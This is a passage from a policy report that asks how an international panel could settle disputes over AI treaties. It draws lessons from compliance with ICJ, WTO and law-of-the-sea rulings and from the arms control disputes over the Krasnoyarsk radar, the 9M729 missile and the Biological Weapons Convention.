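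Americans and Chinese are likely to have made up their minds about each other before any panel reports, which makes opinion in uncommitted countries more important. Chaudoin and Lim tested how 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa responded to accusations of Russian war crimes. They argue that an accusation may have its largest effect, in either direction, in such "swing states".

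### From respondents to governments

Unlike a student with a dollar at stake, a government deciding whether to obey a ruling has lawyers, rival ministries and months to think, and it will meet the same opponent again. It can also publicly reject the ruling, which no player could do because McAdams and Nadler designed their disputes so that nothing competed with the law for players' attention.

Surveys probably exaggerate the effects too. *Bringing the Public Back In* argues that surveys present information in unrealistic conditions to people who lack the prior opinions they would have in a real case. A respondent who has read four sentences about an invented country has little else to base an answer on. In a real dispute over an autonomous weapon, people would hear about the ruling among many other claims, some from their own government.

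Even a real change in public opinion constrains some leaders more than others. Morse and Pratt limit their argument to democracies, where voters can punish a leader. If a panel found that the United States and China had both broken a promise of human control, American officials might have to answer to Congress and a hostile press, while the Chinese government could decide how much of the finding its media reported. A panel that relied on public pressure would therefore punish the United States more than China for the same breach, which gives American negotiators a reason to oppose such a panel.

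Researchers could study the problem more realistically with a crisis exercise in which serving officers command the patrol boats and the losing side denounces the panel before the next encounter. They could then see whether the winning side still holds course.

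## What states did after courts ruled against them

International courts without enforcement powers have ruled against governments for more than a century, so researchers can study how the losing states responded. Most who have counted cases conclude that states usually carry out the final judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). But few of those judgments required a major power to give up something it considered vital to its security, and compliance has been much worse when courts have required this.

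### Counting compliance

Constanze Schulte's 2004 study covered the 27 cases that the ICJ had decided on the merits by the end of 2003. She found that states had openly chosen to disregard only four judgments, the last in 1986, according to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025). *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) examined whether the losers in 14 later judgments had accepted them as final and carried them out reasonably and in good faith. Paulson found that no state had openly defied the court, but he thought that five judgments had met with less compliance than the rest.

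Other researchers have scored similar cases by different rules. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, re-examined Paulson's five cases and found substantial, if imperfect, compliance in most of them. Jones, in *Why Comply*, was more lenient still and excused states that had tried in good faith to comply but failed. Ginsburg and McAdams, who proposed the coordination theory, were stricter and counted any delay of more than a year as non-compliance. The newest count, Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, covers about a decade of judgments up to 2023.

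| Study | Judgments | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27, to the end of 2003 | Did the loser openly refuse? | Open disregard of 4 |
| Ginsburg and McAdams | ICJ cases to 2004 | Did the loser act within a year? | 40% to 86%, depending on how the case reached the court |
| Paulson | 14, from 1989 to 2004 | Acceptance and good-faith performance | 5 weaker cases |
| Llamzon | Paulson's 5 weaker cases | Same as Paulson | Substantial compliance in most |
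| Jones | Judgments since 1986 | Excuses failure despite real effort | No open defiance |
| Webb | 20, in about a decade | Same as Paulson | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 with nothing to obey |

Webb's categories account for only 18 of the 20 judgments she studied. Of the 13 that required something, states fully obeyed five, or 38 percent. That is far below the "perhaps three-fourths" that Joan Donoghue, then an ICJ judge, estimated in 2014. But some of Webb's classifications are debatable. She counts Uganda as having fully obeyed because it paid the first of five instalments of compensation to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She counts the United States as not having obeyed in a case brought by Iran because nobody had reported any talks about compensation seven months after the judgment. She counts a 2023 judgment that rejected Nicaragua's claims against Colombia as partly obeyed, although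 Colombia won and has accepted it.

The samples are also tiny. Garay and colleagues cite Paulson's finding that full compliance fell from 80 percent of decisions before 1987 to 60 percent afterwards. The later period includes only 14 judgments, so reclassifying one state's compliance would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

### Why the rates mislead

In 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi Peninsula, which Nigeria controlled, to Cameroon. Nigeria at first rejected the ruling, then agreed in 2006 to withdraw. Ginsburg and McAdams counted this as non-compliance, but Llamzon counted it as compliance and asked why a settlement that took longer than a year should be considered a failure. His objection is reasonable for a border dispute, since Cameroon will have the peninsula permanently, but even a one-year limit would be far too long for a dispute over an AI training run that takes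 a week.

Paulson relied on public sources and assumed that a state had complied when he found little information and no complaint. That assumption is reasonable for a border, because the neighbour would notice foreign soldiers, but it would be a poor one for a ban on secret training runs, where a lack of complaints might only mean that nobody had found the chips.

The hardest problem in interpreting compliance rates is that states choose which disputes reach a court. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports Yuval Shany's criticism that they may bring only the easy ones. The governments that most want to avoid a ruling can also stay out of court altogether, as China, Russia and the United States mostly do. A high compliance rate among states that do go to court is therefore weak evidence of how the others would behave. Judges select cases too. Llamzon speculates that compliance improved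 after 1986 because the court became more careful about which cases it accepted, roughly as Carrubba and Gabel's model would predict.

A different way of counting gives a gloomier figure. *Non-Compliance with the International Court of Justice* (Srulevitch, 2004), a memo written for an American Jewish organisation shortly before an opinion on Israel's security barrier, lists 13 states that ignored the court. The list includes Morocco, which sent civilians into Western Sahara after a non-binding advisory opinion.

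States have a clearly worse record of complying with interim orders than with judgments. Garay and colleagues cite an estimate that states comply with about half of interim orders, and with fewer in recent years as the court has taken on more contentious cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) gives a similar figure for orders since 2001, but adds that states have always complied when the court ordered a procedural step, such as submitting a report. A tribunal on AI could therefore probably get a state to file reports on a suspicious data centre, though the reports might be of little use. After the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocide in 2020, the country issued presidential directives in response, but its forces went on attacking the Rohingya.

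### Do judges need to please the parties?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argued that the most successful tribunals are dependent ones, whose members the parties appoint for a particular dispute and will not use again if they dislike the result. Independent judges have fixed terms and jurisdiction that the parties accepted in advance, so they can ignore what the parties want. Posner and Yoo thought this makes states disobey these judges or avoid their courts. They were arguing against Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who in 1997 drew up a checklist for effective courts from the two main European ones, with independence high on the list. Posner and Yoo replied that the European Court of Justice works because Europe is unusually united.

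Part of their evidence came from the cases collected by Ginsburg and McAdams. States had complied in 85.7 percent of cases that both sides had agreed to bring, 60 percent of those brought under a treaty clause, and 40 percent of those brought under general declarations. These percentages seem to come from small numbers of cases, since six out of seven is 85.7 percent. Llamzon also found that both sides had agreed to bring three of Paulson's five weaker cases. Even if the pattern is real, two governments that agree to go to court probably both want a settlement, which would make them more likely to comply whoever the judges were.

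Helfer and Slaughter proposed a theory of "constrained independence" in 2005. They argued that states set up independent tribunals because a promise is more credible if the state that made it doesn't control the judge. Governments then keep the judges in check through means such as narrow mandates, appointments, budgets and public criticism. This seems close to how governments behave. The United States let the WTO's Appellate Body rule on its trade policy for years, then blocked appointments to it after deciding that its judges had gone too far.

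By Webb's count, states have complied with 14 of the 15 final decisions by the Law of the Sea Tribunal and by arbitrators acting under the same convention. Posner and Yoo had earlier been sceptical about the tribunal, when it was one of the newest independent courts. Many of the disputes were narrow, though, such as where a maritime boundary ran or whether a state had to release a fishing boat.

For AI, the choice of judges also affects what other countries can learn from a ruling. The United States and China might obey arbitrators they had picked for the case, and might accept no others. But if those arbitrators cleared either country, a chip exporter in a third country could reasonably suspect that the arbitrators wanted to be hired again.

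### France and Japan find another way

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the air above its Pacific atolls, because fallout was reaching their territory. France said the court had no jurisdiction and did not take part in the proceedings. On 22 June, by eight votes to six, the court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on either country. France began a new series of tests the next month and held another series in the summer of 1974.

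From June 1974, French leaders said that year's nuclear tests would be their last in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice treated these statements as a binding promise and closed New Zealand's case against France. France kept the promise but continued testing underground at the same atolls until January 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, the court refused because the original dispute had been about atmospheric tests.

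The lawsuit may have led France to stop atmospheric testing sooner, but France would probably have stopped anyway. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had given up atmospheric testing in 1963, and France could do the same without giving up its weapons.

The closest precedent for a dispute about a technical programme is Australia's case against Japan over whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had used such permits to run a large annual hunt during a ban on commercial whaling. In March 2014 the ICJ ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's programme did not qualify. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to establish what Japanese officials privately intended. They noted that the programme had killed about 3,600 minke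 whales, while Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on nine of them.

Japan said it was disappointed but would comply, and it called off the next season's Antarctic hunt. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Two months later its ships went back to the Antarctic under a new research programme, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, down from a target of about 850. Webb scores the case as no compliance. That seems harsh, because Japan cancelled the permits the court had condemned, and the new programme was much smaller. But scientific reviewers appointed by the International Whaling Commission had said that Japan still hadn't shown why it needed to kill the whales.

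Japan left the international whaling convention in June 2019 and has since hunted whales commercially in its own waters. It no longer hunts in the Antarctic, so Australia eventually got most of what it had sued for. But the immediate cause of Japan's withdrawal was its failure to persuade the International Whaling Commission to allow commercial whaling again.

An AI treaty that exempted safety research would be open to the same manoeuvre. A state that lost a case over a banned training run could stop it, redesign it with a smaller budget and a better research plan, and start again. The claimant would then need a second ruling. The whaling judges showed that a court can test a claim of scientific purpose against the numbers, but they could do so because Japan published its research plans and catches. A state running a secret AI programme would not publish the equivalent information.

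### Russia releases a ship

In September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces seized their ship, the Arctic Sunrise, and detained all thirty people on board. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia had refused to take part and said it would not accept the order.

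The crew were nevertheless home about five weeks later, after the Russian parliament passed an amnesty, and Russia released the ship the following June. Russia never said it was obeying the tribunal. The amnesty let it release the crew as an act of mercy under its own law. Russia was also about to host the Winter Olympics, which may have influenced the decision more than the tribunal's order did.

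In 2017 arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million. Russia did not take part in those proceedings either, but in May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement in which Russia paid €2.7 million. Webb counts this among the 14 cases of compliance under the law of the sea. On a stricter view, Russia paid half of what it owed, two years late. Still, Russia paid something even though the Netherlands could not force it to and relations between the two countries were terrible because of the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

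### Claimants that stop asking

Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States withdrew from the case after the court accepted jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and had to stop and pay compensation. The United States rejected the judgment, and the same year Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras.

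Congress refused further military aid in early 1988. By then the debate was about a Central American peace plan and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and the judgment played little visible part in it. In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinista government that had brought the case. The new government, which wanted American help, dropped the claim for compensation in September 1991, and the United States never paid anything under the judgment.

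The Philippines came close to giving up its victory over China in the same way. In July 2016 arbitrators found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. They also ruled that China's artificial island at Mischief Reef was unlawful because the reef lay in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China called the award null and void. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted Chinese investment and put the award aside, later dismissing it as a piece of paper. Within months of the award, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, as the arbitrators had said it should, but presented this as a favour to a friendlier government.

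Relations between the Philippines and China worsened under Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, who again invoked the 2016 arbitral award. In September 2023 the Philippine coastguard cut a 300-metre floating barrier that China had laid at Scarborough Shoal. Two years later China declared a nature reserve there. China also kept its island at Mischief Reef and built a runway and missile positions on it.

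Other governments have paid more attention to the award than China has. In 2016 a handful called on the parties to respect it, and by 2024 more than twenty had done so. In July 2020 the United States formally adopted the arbitrators' view of most of China's maritime claims. The models of third countries predict this kind of effect, because the award gave those governments a common position on the law. Their support for the award has not been enough to make China leave the reef.

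A claimant under an AI agreement could lose interest in the same way. A small state that won a ruling against the United States over an autonomous weapon would still want American trade and protection, and its next government might want them more. If other parties to the agreement could also ask for compliance, the ruling would not lapse whenever the original claimant changed its mind.

### An order to stop a war

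On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ICJ voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations. The Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order the next day, saying the court needed both sides' consent. Russia was still fighting when Garay and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Ukraine's case had a weak legal basis from the start because Russia had never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Ukraine relied instead on the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had invaded on the false pretext of stopping a genocide. In February 2024 the court decided that it could not hear Ukraine's claim that the invasion broke the convention. It agreed to decide only whether Ukraine itself had committed genocide in the east of the country. An AI power that ignored an interim order could similarly hope the court would later decide it could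 not hear the claim, since courts issue such orders after finding only that they probably have jurisdiction.

The ICJ's order against Russia did not trigger the sanctions, most of which began in February, before the court ruled. Garay and colleagues argue that states owe the duty to obey the ICJ to every other state, so any state could take countermeasures against one that disobeys. Their proposal would give governments that want to act a stronger legal justification, but it would do less to persuade a government that buys Russian oil and prefers to stay out of the dispute.

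Webb also quotes a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman, who predicted that Russia would one day want to rejoin the "family of civilised nations" and would have to comply with the rulings to do so. Something similar happened with Albania. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain for the ships mined in the Corfu Channel, and Albania refused. Britain therefore withheld Albania's share of the gold that German forces had taken from Rome. After communism fell, Albania wanted the gold back. The two countries agreed in 1992 that Albania would pay $2 million, and carried out the deal in 1996.

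### Appeals to an empty bench

The WTO offers a rare comparison of how the same governments behaved under the same rules before and after their court lost its power to bind them. Since December 2019, a government that loses a case has been able to appeal to the empty appeals body, which keeps the panel's ruling from becoming binding and the winner from getting permission to retaliate.

By the end of 2024, losing governments had appealed roughly twenty World Trade Organization panel rulings to an Appellate Body that had too few members to hear them. The United States appealed the rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs, and in 2025 it doubled those tariffs to 50 percent. Indonesia appealed after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore, and kept the ban. India appealed after losing to Australia, Brazil and Guatemala over sugar subsidies.

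Governments have settled a few of the stalled disputes, usually as part of a wider reconciliation. Qatar and Saudi Arabia ended theirs in 2022, after Saudi Arabia lifted its blockade of Qatar. In June 2023 the United States and India settled six trade disputes together, including some with pending appeals. Few governments seem to have appealed in this way and then complied with the panel's ruling.

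Some losing governments don't appeal to the empty appeals body, even though doing so would block the ruling. The United States lost a case about Spanish olives in 2021 and let the ruling become binding, though a second panel later found that it had not complied. The olive duties were worth little to the United States and did not involve a national security claim. Governments appear to use the empty appeals body only when a ruling would harm their interests. That is a problem for a tribunal on frontier AI, because nearly every ruling it made would harm the losing government's interests.

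In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members replaced the appeals process they had lost by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators whose decisions they would treat as final. More than fifty members had joined by 2025, counting each EU country separately. That July, the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU against China in a dispute about patent lawsuits. The arrangement also seems to help settle disputes before a ruling. Australia and China both belong to it, and in April 2023, when a panel was about to rule on China's duties on Australian barley, Australia suspended its case in return for a quick Chinese review. China lifted the duties in August. So China will accept binding decisions about trade from judges it does not control, provided its partners accept them too. The United States has not joined, and in 2025 it was still blocking appointments to the original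 appeals body.

The comparison has limits. The WTO's appeals body collapsed during a trade war between its two largest users, so defiance would have increased somewhat anyway. A stalled WTO ruling also isn't binding, whereas China and Russia defied binding decisions. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate against a country that blocks a case by appealing to the WTO body while it has no members. An AI treaty should at least prevent countries from blocking rulings this way. It could say that a panel's decision takes effect after a fixed period whether or not an appeals body exists to review it.

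### Which losers moved

France, Japan and, in the Arctic Sunrise case, Russia could do most of what the rulings required and still keep what they cared about. France kept its nuclear weapons, Japan kept its whalers, and Russia gave up a ship it had no use for. China could not comply without dismantling a military base, and Russia could not obey the 2022 order without abandoning its war. The United States was in a similar position during the Contra war in the 1980s, but politics later changed in both the United States and Nicaragua.

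Permanent membership of the Security Council does not explain why some states moved toward compliance and others did not, since France did and Russia once did. Taking part in the case explains a little more. Paulson thought that willingness to appear before the court was directly related to compliance, and Japan, the only losing state in these six disputes to argue its case to the end, was also the only one that promised to obey. But France and Russia both stayed away from the proceedings and still moved toward compliance later.

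Six disputes cannot settle the matter, especially since they are famous partly because the losers resisted. But they suggest that a tribunal on AI would have a better chance of being obeyed if its rulings left the loser a tolerable way to comply. A government told to notify its rival before large training runs, or to have an officer approve each attack, can obey and keep its AI programme. A government that believes a training run will give it a decisive lead has no acceptable alternative if the tribunal forbids the run. Losers that first rejected a ruling and later changed course were also slow to do so. Russia took about five weeks to let the Greenpeace crew go home, whereas the secret training run in the example based on the MIRI draft would finish in one week.

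## Arms control commissions with no judge

None of those rulings was about an arms control treaty. When a major power has accused a rival of breaking one, the two have usually argued about it in a private bilateral commission or at a meeting of all the treaty's members. These bodies worked by consensus, so they could not find a state in breach unless that state agreed.

People had thought about alternatives. Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of an American journal, included an article on adjudication and enforcement by the lawyer Louis Sohn. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND research institute, was more worried about what would follow once a breach had come to light. In "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961, he argued that "detecting violations is not enough", because a government tempted to cheat will ask what it stands to lose if someone catches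 it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had examined four possible consequences:

- the reaction of world opinion;
- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military steps to restore the position that country would have been in without the treaty;
- military and political steps that go further.

A ruling might influence the first two, but the injured country would have to take the military steps itself. Iklé held a senior post at the Pentagon when an American satellite later found a large new radar in Siberia.

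### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower would feel safe enough to strike first. A nationwide defence needs large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The radar that the satellite found in July 1983 was near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet Union, and faced north-east across Siberia.

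The treaty provided a Standing Consultative Commission for such complaints. American and Soviet delegations met there in private, with no neutral chair, and each side decided what information to give the other. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the period, the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. He asked Moscow to stop building it until they had resolved the dispute. Starodubov called the charge groundless and refused.

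Both governments knew where the radar was, so they argued only about its purpose. Moscow said it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Washington replied that it looked almost the same as a Soviet radar at Pechora that Moscow acknowledged was for early warning. An outside panel could have judged much of this from photographs. The task would have been similar to deciding whether a large data centre is really used for weather forecasting.

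In September 1987 the Soviet Union let American visitors see the unfinished radar station, and the next month it said construction would stop for a year, which was what Ellis had asked for four years earlier. But Washington now wanted the radar demolished. It instructed its delegation to the treaty's 1988 review to seek dismantling and to "refrain from entering into negotiations" (U.S. State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). On 31 August the U.S. government (1988) said it had been pressing for a correction for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere. The USSR delegation (1988) replied the next day that the station was for tracking space objects.

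Gorbachev then offered to turn the station into an international space research centre, but Washington refused. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he added that the leadership had known this for some time. The admission came six years and three months after the satellite detected the radar, and demolition followed.

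### Why Moscow gave in

In its 1990 compliance report, the US government attributed the change to "our uncompromising demand for strict adherence to arms control treaties" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). However, it had made the same demand for years without success.

Linkage to new treaties is a better explanation. Asia Times recounts that in 1988 the United States began to hold up nuclear arms talks over the radar, which gave Moscow something to gain by giving in. A Soviet planning paper for a summit had already considered, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

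Neither persistence nor linkage explains why Shevardnadze publicly admitted a violation instead of demolishing the radar and saying nothing. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, noted that Moscow was also admitting that its invasion of Afghanistan had been wrong, and no arms treaty depended on that. The new leadership wanted to separate itself from its predecessors. But Gorbachev had been in power since March 1985, so the change of leader alone doesn't explain the timing. Most plausibly, linkage gave Moscow a reason to give up the radar, and Gorbachev's policy of openness made it easier to confess.

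The commission let Washington repeat its complaint, which diplomats could have done anywhere. It never established why the Soviet Union had built the radar there. According to later Soviet accounts, the military chose an inland site because building in the far north would have cost much more. If so, Moscow's explanation was false, but the radar was also weaker evidence of a planned nationwide defence than Washington feared. A competent panel might have reached both conclusions, though each would have been unwelcome to one of the governments.

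### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission had much the same design as the ABM commission. Either side could call a meeting, but no one there had the authority to rule on the dispute.

In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a new Russian cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, and in July 2014 it made the accusation public. It did not ask for a meeting of the treaty's commission until October 2016. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016) reports that the commission had not met for 13 years by then. It met for two days that November, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attending as successors to the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate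 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that each side accused the other and they made no progress.

Russia responded with its own charges about American drones and missile defences. It argued that the launchers the United States had installed in Romania for defensive interceptors could also fire banned cruise missiles. A neutral panel could have examined both the launchers and the Russian missile, but in the commission each side mostly used its own complaint as a reason to reject the other's.

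The United States gave Russia some evidence, including details of the missile's test history, but not the satellite images and flight data that Russian officials said they wanted. The public learned even less. The Congressional Research Service (2017) noted that the US compliance report listed the types of information given to Russia but not the details of the claim, which might have exposed American sources.

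Until late 2017 Russia denied that the missile existed. After the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, Russia acknowledged it but said it could not fly beyond 500 kilometres, according to the U.S. State Department (2018). The commission met again that December. By the end of 2018 the two countries' experts had met five times about the missile, twice in the commission.

In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, finally explained the alleged method. He said that Russia had first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Other governments could not verify his account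 without the flight data.

A column in The Moscow Times (2018) had suggested that Russia use the commission to demonstrate the missile's range. Russia instead invited journalists and foreign military attachés to a display near Moscow in January 2019, where it showed them a launcher and the missile's container and said the range was 480 kilometres. The United States and its NATO allies stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it when it is stationary. The objection was reasonable, though engineers with proper access could have learned a good deal from the missile's fuel and engine. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no neutral body had the right to ask for access.

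NATO governments jointly declared Russia in violation in December 2018. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about six years after first raising the matter, and tested a ground-launched missile at a previously banned range the same month. This was one of the military responses on Iklé's list. Withdrawal freed the United States from a legal restriction that it believed it alone was obeying, but Russia kept its missile and was no longer bound by the treaty either.

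### Insects over Cuba

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Under Article V, members must consult each other about problems. Any member can request a formal consultative meeting, open to all members, which should begin within 60 days. Article VI lets a member take a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

Cuba was the first to ask for a meeting. On 21 October 1996 an American plane, on its way to spray drug crops in Colombia, flew over the island with permission. In December Cuban officials found a crop pest called *Thrips palmi* and accused the United States of dropping it. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner below him. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), a US spokesman later said the plane carried no spraying equipment and had extra fuel in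 its pesticide tanks. A Californian entomologist quoted in the same article said the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean.

On 30 June 1997, Cuba asked for the meeting because it was dissatisfied with the American explanation. Ian Soutar of Britain chaired the meeting in Geneva from 25 to 27 August. *Treaties are like roses* (2022), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders and published by The Trench, finds that the parties apparently had only the first day to present their arguments. Cuba asked for an investigation and the United States objected. Nobody commissioned a genetic analysis of the insects, which might have indicated their origin, or had an independent expert examine the plane.

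According to the BWC meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some members thought the meeting had left matters unresolved, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. The members gave governments another month to send comments. Zanders counts twelve that did so. Tamayo, a journalist, counts ten, and says that eight Western governments found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam drew no definite conclusion.

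On 15 December, five and a half months after Cuba's request, Soutar wrote that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other things. Zanders thinks the process worked well as conflict management, because the two governments roughly agreed to disagree and let the matter rest. That is a real benefit, but the official outcome did little to show whether the United States had attacked Cuban farms.

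### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

Russia called the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes the evidence, which included:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare;
- germ collections that it considered irrelevant to the diseases common in Ukraine;
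- a Turkish drone with equipment that it said could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- funding from a US defence agency.

The United States and Ukraine answered at length, saying that their laboratories studied dangerous diseases under a programme that both had publicly reported for years, and that the convention allows peaceful research.

Eighty-nine members attended the private meeting in September, along with Syria, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. Lentzos sorted the public positions of the attendees, excluding the two accused states.

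| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the convention | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure or said that questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the convention and its procedure without taking a side | 12 |
| Attended but stated no public view | 25 |

The dispute over Russia's charges was very one-sided, but the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says only that members reached no consensus on the outcome. Under the consensus rule, Russia could block a conclusion that its charges were baseless, and the United States could have blocked a conclusion that they were true.

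Russia then took much the same material to the Security Council in a 310-page dossier. It proposed that all 15 Council members, including itself and the United States, form a commission of inquiry and report by 30 November. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, but it would have failed even if all ten abstaining members had supported it, because the three opponents each have a veto. The process took just over four months from Russia's request to the Council vote.

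Lentzos reads the vote as showing that 13 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. That seems slightly too strong, because the vote was on whether to investigate, and governments had several reasons for not wanting to. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records Ireland, Albania and Norway saying that Russia had failed to support its case, and Ghana wanted a convincing initial case before any investigation. But India spoke about using the convention's own procedures, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broader agreement before the Council set a precedent.

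UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. China could therefore continue to say that Russia's questions deserved answers.

### Would a finding have helped?

Supporters of private commissions can point to the ABM commission's early years. In the 1970s the United States complained that Soviet air-defence radars were tracking ballistic missiles in flight, as a missile defence would. Moscow denied wrongdoing, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from its satellites during construction work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. Neither government had to admit anything, and a public hearing might have made both more stubborn.

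These were mostly uncertain cases in which changing course meant giving up little. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says that most American complaints under the treaty fell into "gray" areas. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, thought the commission suited only such cases. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. "The problem is violations." Perle was hostile to much of arms control, but the Krasnoyarsk dispute fits his description. Everard instead argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration sidelined the commission and that accusations in the press made useful talks harder. News of the radar leaked within weeks, so nobody knows whether a longer private discussion would have worked.

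The missile dispute is stronger evidence against relying on secrecy. The United States raised the matter privately for about a year before formally accusing Russia in public, and Russia used that time to deny having such a missile. Private talks spare a government embarrassment whether it corrects a breach or continues it.

A neutral finding would have been most useful to governments not already committed to one side. At the 2022 meeting, 37 of the 90 states present either avoided taking a side or stated no public view. Some probably had diplomatic reasons and would have stayed quiet whatever an inspector found. Others could not easily check the competing claims about germ collections for themselves. All twelve states that supported the convention without taking a side thought a verification procedure would settle such questions.

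Without findings, a false accusation can end the same way as a true one. Soutar's letter could have used the same words if the American plane had really dropped the insects. This helps guilty states. It also helps states that invent charges, because the worst official result they can expect is that members fail to agree. A panel that could dismiss complaints would make false charges riskier, though Russia might still have rejected the panel's answer. Zanders notes that Russia had declined an invitation to join a visit Georgia organised in 2018 to a laboratory that Russia had been making accusations about for years.

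It is much less clear that a finding would have changed the accused powers' behavior. Washington was already certain that the radar and the missile were violations. A ruling against the Krasnoyarsk radar would have given Moscow another reason to demolish it, but the prospect of a new arms treaty was probably a stronger one. A ruling on the missile might have led NATO governments to agree on a position before 2018, but it would not have given Russia a reason to give up a weapon it wanted.

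These histories cannot settle the question, because no comparable dispute between major powers went to a judge. They also cover only disputes that became public. A commission that quietly persuades a government to correct a small breach may leave no public record, so failures are easier to find than successes.

None of the four disputes tested a process that was both secret and neutral, either. If the United States and China set up a commission to run their AI incident channel, vetted experts could first report privately to both governments. The accused government could then correct a breach before anyone published the finding.

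## Treaty organisations that issue findings

The members of some larger treaty organisations can find a state in breach even if it objects. They vote on evidence that inspectors or the parties have gathered, then mostly rely on other governments to act. These organisations are the nearest existing equivalents of the Executive Council in the MIRI draft.

### Iran in 2005 and 2006

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors and analysts in the Secretariat establish the facts, and the 35 governments on the Board decide whether those facts amount to non-compliance. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the Secretariat's work as technical and the Board's as fundamentally political. A finding of non-compliance needs only a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Once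 the Board makes that finding, it must report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency's statute sets no deadline for doing so.

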